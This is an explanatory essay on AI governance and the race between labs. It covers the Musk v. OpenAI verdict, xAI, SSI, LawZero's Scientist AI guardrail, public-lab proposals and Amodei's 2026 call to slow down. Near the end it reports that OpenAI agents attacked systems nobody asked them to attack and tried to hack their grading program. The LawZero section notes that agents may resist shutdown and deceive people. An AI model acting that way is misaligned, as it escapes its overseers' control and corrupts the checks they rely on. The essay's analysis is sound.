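Each claim had its own cut-off date, which The American Bazaar lists as 5 August 2021, 5 August 2022 and 14 November 2021. OpenAI said any harm had occurred before those dates, since Musk's direct donations stopped in 2017 and the for-profit began in 2019. Musk replied that the breach was not complete, or he did not know of it, until Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023. The judge had twice declined to settle this herself because it was a factual dispute.

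The jury never reached the questions at the heart of Musk's case (Michigan Public, 2026), so no court has decided whether OpenAI broke its charitable purpose. Both sides overstated the verdict. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, called it "substantive", saying it meant Musk had held back his claims to use against a competitor. The jury rejected Musk's account of the timing but made no finding about why he waited. Musk wrote that Altman and Brockman had undoubtedly stolen a charity and that the only question was when, but the jury had not found that they stole anything.

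Musk had asked for up to $134 billion, roughly the value of the Foundation's stake at the recapitalisation, to be paid to OpenAI's charity rather than to him. He also wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman and reverse the conversion. His damages expert had been testifying before the judge for an hour when the clerk announced that the jury had finished deliberating.

Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, saying the decision would set "a precedent to loot charities" (Washington Examiner, *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*). The verdict sets no such precedent because it was about a missed deadline, though it does show future donors that they may lose their claim by waiting. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Gonzalez Rogers suggested an appeal would be difficult, because the timing was a question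 of fact and the jury had substantial evidence for its answer. Murray and Andhov expect an appeal court to consider only the timing. For now, the question of charitable purpose rests with the attorneys general, who have said they do not object to the new structure.

### The delayed listing

The verdict removed the largest legal obstacle to selling OpenAI's shares to the public. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described the company as still on track for one of the largest listings in history, although witnesses who called Altman dishonest had damaged his reputation. OpenAI filed confidential paperwork on 8 June but had not chosen a date for the listing. O'Brien quotes its explanation that some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company".

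In September Altman ruled out a listing in 2026, saying it would be an ill-advised moment to go public "given everything happening with safety". He also defended OpenAI's complicated structure, which he said existed for times like this, when the company might have to make decisions that were not obviously in its shareholders' interest. Ma (2026) adds in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* that OpenAI had been leaning towards a delay since June, when SpaceX's shares jumped after its listing and then quickly fell.

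The IPO delay is weak evidence that the structure was working, because waiting also suited the business. By December, OpenAI expected to list in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). It had cut a private fundraising target from $30 billion to $20 billion, and its target valuation from at least $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion, because investors were less interested than it had hoped.

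A stock market listing would add shareholders who expect growth, but it could also make the Foundation more independent. The Foundation could sell many of its ordinary shares and still appoint the company's directors through its Class N stock. If it invested the proceeds elsewhere, it would lose less by stopping a profitable release. But the employees who forced the old board to give way in 2023 would still have their own shares to protect.

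## 2023 to 2026: new labs, and the non-profit and public routes still being tried

Two of OpenAI's founders later started rival labs. Elon Musk set up xAI in March 2023, five years after leaving OpenAI's board. Ilya Sutskever announced Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024, about a month after leaving OpenAI. Musk reused the 2015 argument that Google needed a counterweight, this time naming OpenAI as a rival too. Sutskever named no rival, but he promised to shield SSI from the commercial pressure that OpenAI had accepted.

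### xAI, the "third option"

In April 2023 Musk told the television host Tucker Carlson that OpenAI was training its AI to lie, and that Larry Page had not taken AI safety seriously. He said he would therefore create a "third option", though he was starting very late. A few weeks earlier, when xAI already existed, he had signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asking every lab to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In July he said he would pause the most advanced AI if he could, but that a pause seemed unrealistic, so xAI would try to build it in a good way.

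Preferring a pause is consistent with competing if none comes. But Musk did not wait to see whether anyone would agree to a pause, and one at the frontier would also have helped a lab that was starting late.

Musk thought xAI's system would be safer because it would want above all to understand the universe, and would preserve humanity as an interesting part of it. Scott Alexander, who had criticised OpenAI's plan for openness in 2015, replied that an AI could satisfy its curiosity about people without letting them live well. He added that nobody knew how to reliably give an AI curiosity or any other chosen goal.

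The counterweight argument works only if the new lab is more careful than its rivals, and xAI has done badly on this. In July 2025 its chatbot, Grok, praised Hitler in public posts after xAI changed its instructions, and the company apologised. Days later xAI released its next model, Grok 4, without a public safety report, which researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised. In 2026 xAI received a failing grade from the Future of Life Institute, whose letter Musk had signed. A defender could say that offensive posts are a poor guide to catastrophic risk, and that another competitor makes it harder for OpenAI or Google to dominate. But the second point supports having many labs whether or not any of them are careful.

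xAI began as a Nevada benefit corporation, with the stated purpose of creating "a material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole". According to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*, Nevada law required a yearly outside assessment of how well it was doing this, and a public report. CNBC found in 2025 that xAI had given up the status by 9 May 2024. At that time Musk was in court with his first lawsuit against OpenAI, which accused it of abandoning its mission for profit. A benefit corporation is not a charity, so xAI broke no promise to donors. But the episode shows how little the form binds a company whose controlling owner no longer wants it.

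xAI now belongs to SpaceX, whose share prospectus shows how much it costs to compete in AI. According to *SpaceX Files Its S-1* (2026), the AI division, which combines xAI with the social network X, had revenue of $3.2 billion and an operating loss of $6.36 billion in 2025. It spent $12.7 billion on buildings and equipment that year, more than SpaceX spent on its rocket and satellite businesses combined. Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing* reports that the division spent another $7.72 billion on capital projects in the first quarter of 2026, which is about $86 million a day.

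Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet business, makes most of the company's profit and helps pay for this. In 2018 Musk wanted to fund OpenAI similarly, from Tesla's car sales. He also now has the control that his co-founders refused him in 2017. According to the prospectus, he had 85% of the votes in SpaceX (Fortune, 2026). In November 2026 SpaceX was negotiating a merger with Tesla, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, estimates that Musk could hold about 74% of the votes in the combined company if his special shares carry over. Other shareholders cannot outvote him if they dislike how he uses AGI, though they can sell their shares.

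### Safe Superintelligence and its patient investors

Sutskever's lab, Safe Superintelligence, tried to avoid commercial pressure by having nothing to sell. Its founding statement says that the lab has "one goal and one product" and that its business model protects safety from short-term commercial pressures. The lab intends to improve its AI "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead at every stage, so that it can "scale in peace".

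A lab with no customers has no launch dates to meet and no reason to rush out a product to match a competitor's. It can also use nearly all its computing power for research. Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that SSI was less outmatched than its funding suggested, because the big labs use much of their compute to serve customers.

The statement does not say what SSI would do if safety fell behind, or who would decide that it had. Hetzner (2024) pointed out that it also left unclear how investors would earn a return and whether SSI would cap their profits. Investors who accept years without revenue still expect a return eventually, and SSI's only planned product is superintelligence. They have less reason than an ordinary company's shareholders to demand a quick release, but more reason to object if SSI decides never to release anything.

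They have invested a great deal on those terms. SSI raised $2 billion in 2025 at a valuation of $32 billion, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Sutskever raises $2 billion for AI startup with no product*. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) reported that by July 2026 it had raised more than $7 billion without releasing a notable model or research paper. Its owners include the venture capital firms Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia, and Reuters' *Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says* reported that Alphabet and Nvidia had invested too. Both have other interests in the race, since Alphabet owns Google DeepMind and Nvidia sells chips to nearly every lab.

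SSI has relied on both Google and Nvidia for computing. It mainly used Google's chips until Nvidia invested in 2026, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab*. Before investing, Nvidia obtained "rare access into the company's closely guarded research", according to NVIDIA's announcement (2026). So a supplier to SSI's competitors has inspected work that the public and independent safety researchers have not seen. SSI has a good reason for secrecy, because publishing a dangerous method would help less careful labs, but it also means outsiders have to trust SSI's promise to keep safety ahead.

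SSI may be becoming less insulated from commercial pressure. Sutskever told Patel that he might change the plan of going straight to superintelligence, partly because development could take a long time and partly because people need to see powerful AI to understand it. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported in August that some investors were thought to be pressing him for progress towards a product. One of them, Gavin Baker, said SSI would launch its first language model within days.

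Outside experts told Globes that the model might keep learning after training by changing its own internal settings as it read. If so, SSI would have a safety problem that its rivals mostly avoid. A lab usually tests a fixed model before release, but if the model keeps learning, the results may not apply to later versions.

SSI also lost its chief executive and co-founder, Daniel Gross, to Meta in 2025. Meta hired him after it tried to buy the company and Sutskever refused.

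### LawZero's AI without goals

In June 2025 Yoshua Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit, to develop what he calls "Scientist AI" rather than to race OpenAI to AGI. Scientist AI would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals of its own. Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, thinks the main danger comes from AI agents, which pursue goals by taking actions in the world. An agent with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, and a capable one may deceive people to prevent it.

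LawZero started with about $30 million from donors including the Future of Life Institute, Jaan Tallinn, Open Philanthropy and Schmidt Sciences, former Google chairman Eric Schmidt's foundation. Bengio expected this to pay for roughly eighteen months of basic research. In early 2026, xAI's division spent about $30 million on capital projects every eight or nine hours.

Bengio and his colleagues described the design in a February 2025 paper, "Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks". Scientist AI has two parts: one proposes theories that could explain the data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions. Today's language models learn largely by imitating what people write, including their mistakes and lies. Scientist AI would instead treat a written claim as evidence that somebody made it, then work out which explanations are likely. Bengio compares it to a psychologist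 who can understand a dangerous patient without sharing the patient's aims.

The system also has to keep track of its uncertainty. If T stands for a theory and D for the data, it estimates the chance that a proposed action, a, will cause harm by averaging over all the theories:

P(harm | a, D) = Σ P(T | D) × P(harm | a, T).

Suppose an agent wants to change the software that runs a power station. The figures here are invented.

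| Theory | Probability that the theory is true | Chance of harm if it is true | Contribution to the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The change is routine | 90% | 0.1% | 0.09% |
| It contains a minor error | 9% | 2% | 0.18% |
| It disables a safety system | 1% | 60% | 0.60% |

The total risk is 0.87%. A system that used only the theory it rated most probable would report 0.1%, because most of the risk comes from a theory it gave a low probability. If people had set the limit at 0.5%, a program using the full average would block the change.

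This use could matter soonest, because a company could put such a guardrail between its own agents and the world. LawZero would then not need to win customers from OpenAI or Anthropic. In terms of the break-even condition, it would aim to lower the rival's risk directly. It would add little to the race, because it sells no agents and does not try to make them more capable.

The published case is stronger in theory than in practice. "Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?", a 2024 paper by Bengio and colleagues, proves that an ideal system of this type can put an upper limit on the chance of harm if the true theory is among those it considers. They tested the idea in a simple simulated gambling game. A real guardrail could only approximate the calculation and might miss the true theory. Early in 2026 Bengio told Fortune that he had become much more optimistic about a technical solution,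 but LawZero had not yet shown a Scientist AI on the scale of a commercial model.

Small risks also add up. If an agent takes 1,000 independent actions, each with a 0.1% chance of serious harm, the chance that at least one causes serious harm is 63%. The guardrail therefore has to judge long plans as a whole or apply extremely strict limits. Strict limits would block a lot of useful work, so a company in a race would be tempted to relax them.

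The writer Gwern Branwen made a broader objection in 2016, in "Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs". He argued that customers will prefer systems that act over systems that only advise, because people are slow to read advice and carry it out. Anyone can also turn a good predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would achieve a goal and then taking that action. Bengio's guardrail can be useful even if agents remain in use, but he needs control over who can use the predictor underneath it.

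Bengio has also said that the guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. LawZero, a $30 million charity, cannot train such a system from scratch, so it plans to start with open models that others have trained. Bengio told *The Guardian* that he hoped to demonstrate the method well enough to persuade donors, governments or AI labs to pay for it at full scale. His plan avoids a race for products, but it needs someone with a frontier lab's budget to adopt it.

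The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), another new non-profit, shares LawZero's interest in guarantees. It brings together researchers from cryptography and other fields who want to define safety precisely before anyone builds the system. Cryptographers state their assumptions about what an attacker can do, then prove that a code is secure under them. They also prove that some goals are impossible, which saves others from attempting them. RESI wants similar results for AI, including proofs that safe parts remain safe when combined.

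A proof of this kind could apply to models far stronger than any the institute could afford to build. Specifying what to prove is harder, because "this message stays secret" is much easier to define than "this system does no harm". MIRI worked on mathematical guarantees for years and came to doubt that they would arrive in time.

### Ai2 and EleutherAI, the non-profits that publish everything

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen started in Seattle in 2014, trains language models. In November 2025 it released Olmo 3, whose largest version has 32 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Ai2 publishes the finished model's parameters, as many companies do, but also the training text, the code and copies of the model from different stages of training, so that outsiders can study how a behaviour developed.

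In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia promised $152 million over five years to an Ai2-led programme to build open models for science. Nvidia's share was $77 million, slightly more than the government's.

EleutherAI began in 2020 as a group of volunteers on Discord who wanted to reproduce GPT-3, which OpenAI had kept private. They thought independent researchers needed to be able to examine such models to make them safe. In 2022 they released GPT-NeoX-20B, which had 20 billion parameters compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. The cloud company CoreWeave lent them the hardware. EleutherAI became a formal non-profit institute in 2023 and largely stopped trying to match the size of commercial models.

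The table compares these organisations with three of the companies. Anthropic's figure comes from *Anthropic's IPO takes outside money and keeps the vote* (Linford, 2026) and covers only its fixed payments for computing.

| Organisation | Money | Largest model of known size |
|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI | Grants and donated computing | 20 billion parameters |
| Ai2 | $152 million over five years for its main open-model programme | 32 billion |
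| LawZero | About $30 million at launch | None |
| Safe Superintelligence | More than $7 billion raised | None |
| xAI | $12.7 billion of capital spending in 2025, including X | 3 trillion, according to Musk |
| Anthropic | $265.6 billion in fixed computing payments | Unpublished |

Parameter counts are a rough measure, since a small recent model can beat a large old one. Funding is a better measure, and the funding for Ai2's five-year programme would cover less than two days of capital spending by SpaceX's AI division.

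Small models have still produced useful safety research. In 2025 EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on text they had filtered to remove material about dangerous biology. The models lost little general ability, and they resisted up to 10,000 further training steps meant to teach them the missing knowledge. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training. An independent group has to train a model from scratch to run this experiment, because nobody can remove a text from a commercial model that has already learned from it. The researchers also found that a filtered model can still use dangerous information if somebody supplies it in the question.

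Anthropic's founders argue that some dangers appear only in the most capable models, and an experiment on a model with 6.9 billion parameters cannot test that claim. But non-profits don't always have to pay to train a larger model, because Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot have published the parameters of very large ones. Moonshot's Kimi K2, released in July 2025, has a trillion parameters. Outsiders can examine and modify such a model, though they cannot repeat its training. Research away from the frontier is therefore most useful for finding what causes a behaviour, and least useful for testing whether the newest private system is safe.

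Open research can also help the companies that are racing. Meta trained its first LLaMA model partly on text from the Pile, a large dataset that EleutherAI had assembled, and used only part of that dataset. A non-profit that publishes everything cannot choose which companies benefit. Ai2 and EleutherAI can reasonably answer that models of their size teach the leading labs little and let universities study much more, though this defence would weaken if their models caught up with those of the leading labs.

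### A CERN for AI

Governments are the only likely source of enough non-commercial money to fund a leading lab. People have called for a "CERN for AI" since at least 2017, when the psychologist Gary Marcus proposed one in *The New York Times*. CERN's member states pay according to their national income, and each has one vote on its council. CERN's convention rules out military work and requires it to make its results public.

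The proposals that borrow its name, or the Manhattan Project's, would create very different institutions.

| Proposal | Who pays | Who governs | Who may use the results | Effect on private labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERN for AI (Centre for Future Generations, 2025) | European governments, allies and companies | Mainly the member governments | Members and partners, with limits on dangerous research | Adds a public lab beside them |
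| Multinational AGI Consortium (2023) | Member states | Member states jointly | Members, who share the benefits | Bans them from advanced AI work |
| US "Manhattan Project-like" programme (2024) | US Congress | US government | The United States | Gives the leading ones contracts |

The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, estimated that its proposed laboratory would need €30 billion to €35 billion in its first three years. That is about $12 billion to $14 billion a year, close to what SpaceX's AI division, xAI, spent on capital projects in 2025. By early 2026, xAI was spending at a rate of $31 billion a year. A European lab with this budget could have done serious research, but even before it opened, its planned spending would have been less than half of xAI's.

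Europe has so far funded something much smaller. In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, compared a plan for shared AI computing centres to CERN, but companies would use them to build their own models. In November the Commission started RAISE, a pilot institute for AI in science, with €107 million, about 0.3% of the think tank's estimate.

Switzerland has gone furthest towards a public model. In September 2025, two federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a 70-billion-parameter model, along with its training recipe. Anyone, including companies, may use it. Apertus showed that public institutions can train a large model on a public computer, but not that they can keep up with private labs.

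Whether a public laboratory reduces the danger depends mostly on what happens to the other labs. If it joins the race, it adds another competitor, and voters may demand that it win. It could instead do slow, careful safety work and give the results away. The private labs would still determine how fast AI advances, but they would have better methods to use.

In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium that would be the only body allowed to train the most advanced AI systems. Governments would enforce a limit on everyone else's computing. This is close to the single careful project that Demis Hassabis wanted, except that states would run it. It would remove the pressure to hurry, but only if the United States and China both joined and trusted the inspections. If they could agree to that, they might also be able to agree on a limit without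 building AGI together.

A single project would concentrate power too. Dividing votes among countries on a council offers some protection, but the country that hosts the computers could seize them in a crisis. The research group Forethought suggested in 2025 that Intelsat, the satellite organisation founded in 1964, was a more realistic model than CERN. Its members invested and voted in proportion to their use of the system, which gave the United States a majority at first and a smaller share as other countries' use grew. The United States might accept such terms for AGI because it would start in charge. For the same reason, China might treat the project as an American lab with foreign investors.

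In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a government programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Public money would replace private investment in part of the work but would give the labs a stronger reason to hurry. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warned in 2025 that China might sabotage such a project rather than let it succeed.

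International science is also slow. ITER, the fusion reactor that China, the European Union, the United States and four other partners are building in France, announced in 2024 that full research would not start until 2034, twenty-eight years after the partners signed their agreement. A laboratory that had to overtake Google would fail with delays like that. If governments had stopped everyone else, the delay would mostly postpone the benefits and allow more time for testing.

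CERN's rule of publishing its results would cause a different problem for an AI laboratory. Physicists can safely publish how they found a particle, but a method for building a dangerous AI may be easy to copy. The most sensitive work would have to stay secret, so a laboratory run by several governments would be less like CERN than its supporters suggest.

### Donors, talent and who appoints the board

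Public and non-profit labs have an advantage over the companies because they can stop without costing shareholders a return. They can also study problems that no customer will pay to solve, though they still depend on their funders.

LawZero's donors overlap with the owners of a leading lab. Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder, were both early investors in Anthropic. Nvidia, which is paying for half of Ai2's open-model programme, profits when labs buy more chips. These ties don't prove that donors influence the research. An investor who gives to LawZero may want protection in case Anthropic fails, and a grant gives the donor no vote. Still, a charity with few donors cannot easily replace them, and it may hesitate to publish something that would damage them all. Government grants would spread the risk, though politicians can cut funding as quickly as donors can.

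Pay is an even greater obstacle for non-profits now than it was for OpenAI in 2015. Matt Deitke led work on Ai2's image-and-text model, Molmo, before leaving to start a company. In 2025, according to *The New York Times*, Meta hired him, then aged 24, for about $250 million over four years, which is more than the five-year grant for Ai2's open models. Non-profits can offer academic freedom and the right to publish, which the leading labs increasingly restrict. A group working on proofs or small models can do well with a few dozen people who care about the problem, but a non-profit trying to build AGI first would need hundreds of the researchers Meta wants to hire.

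The accountability objection applies even to a non-profit with plenty of money and staff. Its directors usually choose their own successors, and the people it is supposed to help have no say. It can therefore follow a mistaken theory of safety for years, as long as its donors agree with the theory.

Maria Eitel, the founder of the Nike Foundation, chairs LawZero's board, which also includes Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the head of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, and Bengio. The board brings experience from outside AI, but the public did not choose its members and cannot remove them. LawZero could reduce this problem by letting universities, governments or civil-society groups appoint some directors for fixed terms, though these directors might also bring their own interests, as the members of DeepMind's first oversight board did.

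For now, a mistake by LawZero's directors would waste some donations and a few years of research. Their accountability will matter far more if Bengio's method works and someone pays to train a model with it at the scale of the leading ones. The directors could then have to decide who may use one of the world's most capable predictors, a role much like the one Altman suggested to Musk in 2015 for a group of five people.

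## 2022 to 2026: did the founders create the race, and can they slow it?

Most of the spending that non-profit labs cannot match came after 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Whether the founders of OpenAI and its rivals caused the race that followed depends on what would have happened without their labs. Nobody can observe that, so the best evidence is what other companies were already doing in 2022 and how they reacted to ChatGPT.

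### Google's response to ChatGPT

Google had announced a conversational model called LaMDA in May 2021, eighteen months before ChatGPT, but had not released it to the public. In December 2022 its executives told staff that Google had to move more cautiously than a start-up, because wrong answers would do more damage to its reputation. But *The New York Times* soon reported that managers had declared a "code red", and a month later it described an internal presentation that proposed to "recalibrate" how much risk Google would accept and to speed up ethical reviews.

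Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023. An advertisement showed Bard making a mistake about the James Webb telescope, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. The same week, Microsoft put OpenAI's technology into its search engine, Bing, and Satya Nadella told The Verge that he wanted people to know "we made them dance". According to *The New York Times*, two employees who reviewed Google's AI products tried to stop Bard's release that March. Google said senior leaders had weighed the risks and approved a limited, experimental launch.

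On 20 April Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain and put Demis Hassabis in charge, saying the combined team would speed up its progress. The merger ended the separate existence that DeepMind's founders had spent years trying to secure. Google also became more secretive. *The Washington Post* reported that Jeff Dean had told researchers they could publish their work only after Google had turned it into products.

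In the 2013 race model, a team that sees a rival close by takes fewer precautions, and Google behaved much like that in the winter of 2022 to 2023. It was slower to raise its spending. Alphabet's capital spending was $31.5 billion in 2022 and $32.3 billion in 2023, then rose to $52.5 billion in 2024 and about $91 billion in 2025. In February 2026, the company planned to spend at least $175 billion that year.

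Fear of OpenAI may explain Google's hurried products better than it explains the later boom in building computing capacity. In *Frontier Overhangs*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson (2026) argues that AI agents use so much computing that customers need everything the industry is building. If so, much of the spending would have come eventually, whichever company had released the first popular chatbot.

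### The case that the new labs sped things up

Like Google, DeepMind and Anthropic could have started the rush in 2022 but chose not to. DeepMind described a chatbot called Sparrow in September without releasing it, and Anthropic had kept Claude private since the spring.

In 2023 Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in *The Atlantic* that OpenAI released ChatGPT quickly partly because its leaders had heard rumours of a rival chatbot from Anthropic. Anthropic had withheld Claude to avoid setting off a race, but the rumours seem to have been enough to start one. This is the best evidence that founding more labs sped up the race, because OpenAI was hurrying to beat a company that its own former staff had started.

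### The case that it would have happened anyway

Large companies were competing for AI researchers before OpenAI existed. In December 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two students, one of them Ilya Sutskever, auctioned their tiny company after their neural network won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Google, Microsoft, China's Baidu and the young DeepMind all bid, and Google won with a bid of $44 million. The big companies wanted better speech and image recognition rather than AGI, but they were already paying for the methods that later labs used.

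Google published the transformer, the design behind nearly all modern language models, in 2017. OpenAI described GPT-3 in May 2020, and within about fifteen months Huawei in China, Naver in South Korea and AI21 in Israel had announced models of similar size. Their speed shows that the methods were easy to copy once someone had demonstrated them. It also suggests that OpenAI's demonstration prompted the copying.

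Character.AI is the strongest example for this side. Its founders were two Google engineers who had worked on LaMDA, and neither came from OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic. They left in 2021, frustrated that Google would not release the model, and opened their own chatbot to the public in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT.

Falling costs would have made a long delay unlikely. Researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, estimated that better methods halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every 8 months. They also found that the computing a dollar buys doubles about every 30 months. If both trends hold, the cost of matching an existing model halves every T months, where

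1/T = 1/8 + 1/30, which gives T ≈ 6.3.

Over three years the cost falls by a factor of about 50. Outsiders estimate that the computing for GPT-3 cost roughly $5 million in 2020, so by 2023 a similar model would have cost about $100,000, which thousands of organisations could afford. But the first trend depends partly on the labs in question, which developed some of the better methods. In 2022, for example, DeepMind found that developers had been training models that were too large on too little text.

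OpenAI's leaders used the same trends to argue that superintelligence would be hard to stop. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote that the cost of building it was falling every year, that the number of developers was "rapidly increasing", and that preventing it would take "something like a global surveillance regime". They did not mention that former OpenAI staff had founded one of the new developers and that an OpenAI co-founder had founded another.

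The founders probably made the race start sooner rather than created it. Character.AI and the quick copies of GPT-3 suggest that somebody would have released a good chatbot within a year or two. Google's long hesitation suggests that it would not have been the one to do so, and would have stayed cautious for longer.

People also disagree about how much a year or two matters. Amodei thinks researchers could not have used extra time well in 2023, because they could not have learned much from models that weak. If he is right, starting the race early did little harm to safety research. But governments and courts also need time to prepare, and they could have used those years however weak the models were.

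In 2023, OpenAI gave another argument for starting early. If progress started late, developers would already have a large stock of chips to use, and AI might improve dangerously fast. Starting sooner would make the change more gradual. This argument requires that AI developers not speed up the growth of the chip supply, but in February 2024 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Altman was trying to raise as much as $7 trillion to expand it.

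### How talk of a race can start one

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University argued that talk of a race is risky even when nobody is racing, because it makes people feel insecure, discourages careful debate about how to use AI, and makes cooperation look naive. If it leads to a real race, developers have a reason to neglect safety, conflict between states becomes more likely, and the winner may hold dangerous power over everyone else. Such talk raises what the 2013 model calls enmity.

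The process doesn't require anyone to be dishonest. One side announces that it must win, the other treats the announcement as a threat and spends more, and the first cites that spending as proof that it was right.

Something like this happened with nuclear missiles. In the late 1950s American intelligence agencies thought the Soviet Union might have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years, and John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on closing the "missile gap". By the autumn of 1961 the agencies had learned that the Soviets had very few. The United States still built about a thousand Minuteman missiles, and the Soviet Union built a comparable force. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, admitted in 1967 that the United States would have built a smaller arsenal if it had had better information, and that the Soviet build-up was partly a reaction to the American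 one.

The Manhattan Project shows that a race can continue after the rival has dropped out. Its scientists feared a German bomb, but Germany had given up any serious attempt by 1942. When the Allies confirmed this in late 1944, the physicist Joseph Rotblat was the only person to leave the project on grounds of conscience. He later recalled that General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, had already said that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets.

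AI founders have also kept racing as the rivals they cited changed. OpenAI's founders wanted to beat Google in 2015, and two years later Musk cited China's national AI plan as another reason to restructure. DeepMind had helped to provoke that plan. The investor Kai-Fu Lee, who once ran Google's business in China, calls the victories of DeepMind's AlphaGo over Asian champions China's "Sputnik moment". AlphaGo beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie in May 2017, and Beijing published the plan in July.

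A company that wants something from Washington gains more by naming China as its rival than by naming Google. In March 2025 OpenAI told the US government that if Chinese developers could train on any data while American companies could not use copyrighted works, "the race for AI is effectively over". That year supporters of a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws warned that America would lose to China without it. Amodei publicly opposed the ban, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop it. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the supposed arms race "a critical asset for US AI firms", because it wins them the support of their own government and possibly of others.

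### The reply that the rivalry is real

A claim can be useful to a company and still be true. Freethink's *Governing AGI* reports that the United States was treating advanced chips as a matter of national security by 2018. The US government banned exports of high-performance AI chips to China in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT was released, so the chatbot race cannot have caused the ban.

Chinese companies have since shown they can compete. In January 2025 DeepSeek released a reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's best public one, and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said he is aiming for AGI. An article from the Civitas Institute, a conservative research centre in Texas, describes the American lead as slim and shrinking. It concludes that the government should drop its antitrust cases against large technology companies, the kind of conclusion that worries AI Now.

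However, a country can want to lead in AI without racing to build superintelligence. In 2025 ÓhÉigeartaigh argued that there was little evidence that the Chinese government was in such a race. Its published plans concentrated on spreading AI through industry and public services. This matters for policy because a government that mainly wants useful applications has less to lose from a limit on the most dangerous systems.

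Even if the race is real, going faster may be unwise, as Katja Grace's arms-race example showed.

### Amodei's three steps

In 2023 tens of thousands of people signed the Future of Life Institute's call for a six-month pause, but no lab paused. By 2026 the labs were making similar proposals. In June Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the US government also took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days that month. The government then restricted OpenAI's. This showed that a government could at least stop a release, though founders had often said that nobody could stop AI.

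On 12 September Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mostly because AI was helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading them. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet. He thought an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the danger.

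Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside every leading lab, coordinating safety standards and limits on speed among companies in democracies, and seeking agreement with authoritarian governments. Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly supported his call the same day. Two days earlier, Nvidia's Jensen Huang had objected to slowing down.

The table compares these steps with the measures that followed in November.

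| Proposal | Whom it binds | Who could enforce it | Position under US competition law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators inside labs | Anthropic, by its own promise | Nobody outside Anthropic, without a new law | A company may open itself to inspection |
| Coordination among democracies | Nobody yet | Governments, if they legislate | Risky as a private agreement, safe as a legal duty |
| Global coordination | Nobody yet | The governments that sign | The law targets agreements between companies, not treaties |
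| Six-week delay in pretraining | Anthropic | Nobody | Lawful when a company decides alone |
| OpenAI's capability limits | Nobody yet | OpenAI has not said | Lawful if each lab sets its own, risky if they agree on them |

Only the evaluators had an effect quickly, and their first large report shows both what they can do and how Anthropic can limit them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives METR's overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could speed up other developers. That is a sensible precaution in a race, but it means readers have to trust METR on much of the argument. METR had at least secured the right to reveal that the redactions existed and whether they mattered.

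The public part was awkward for Anthropic. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports a finding that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Amodei had said much the same about the whole industry, so the finding supports his view. It also shows that his call for a slowdown had so far done little to slow his own company.

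Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside large banks. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervisors have power because the government sends them and can impose fines. Karpf also expects evaluators on ordinary salaries, working beside much better-paid staff, to be tempted to apply for jobs at the company they are checking. Karpf thinks the arrangement is more like Enron's with its auditor, Arthur Andersen, which approved Enron's accounts before the energy company collapsed in 2001. Amodei does want governments to require evaluators at every lab, which would answer part of this objection.

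### What competition law allows

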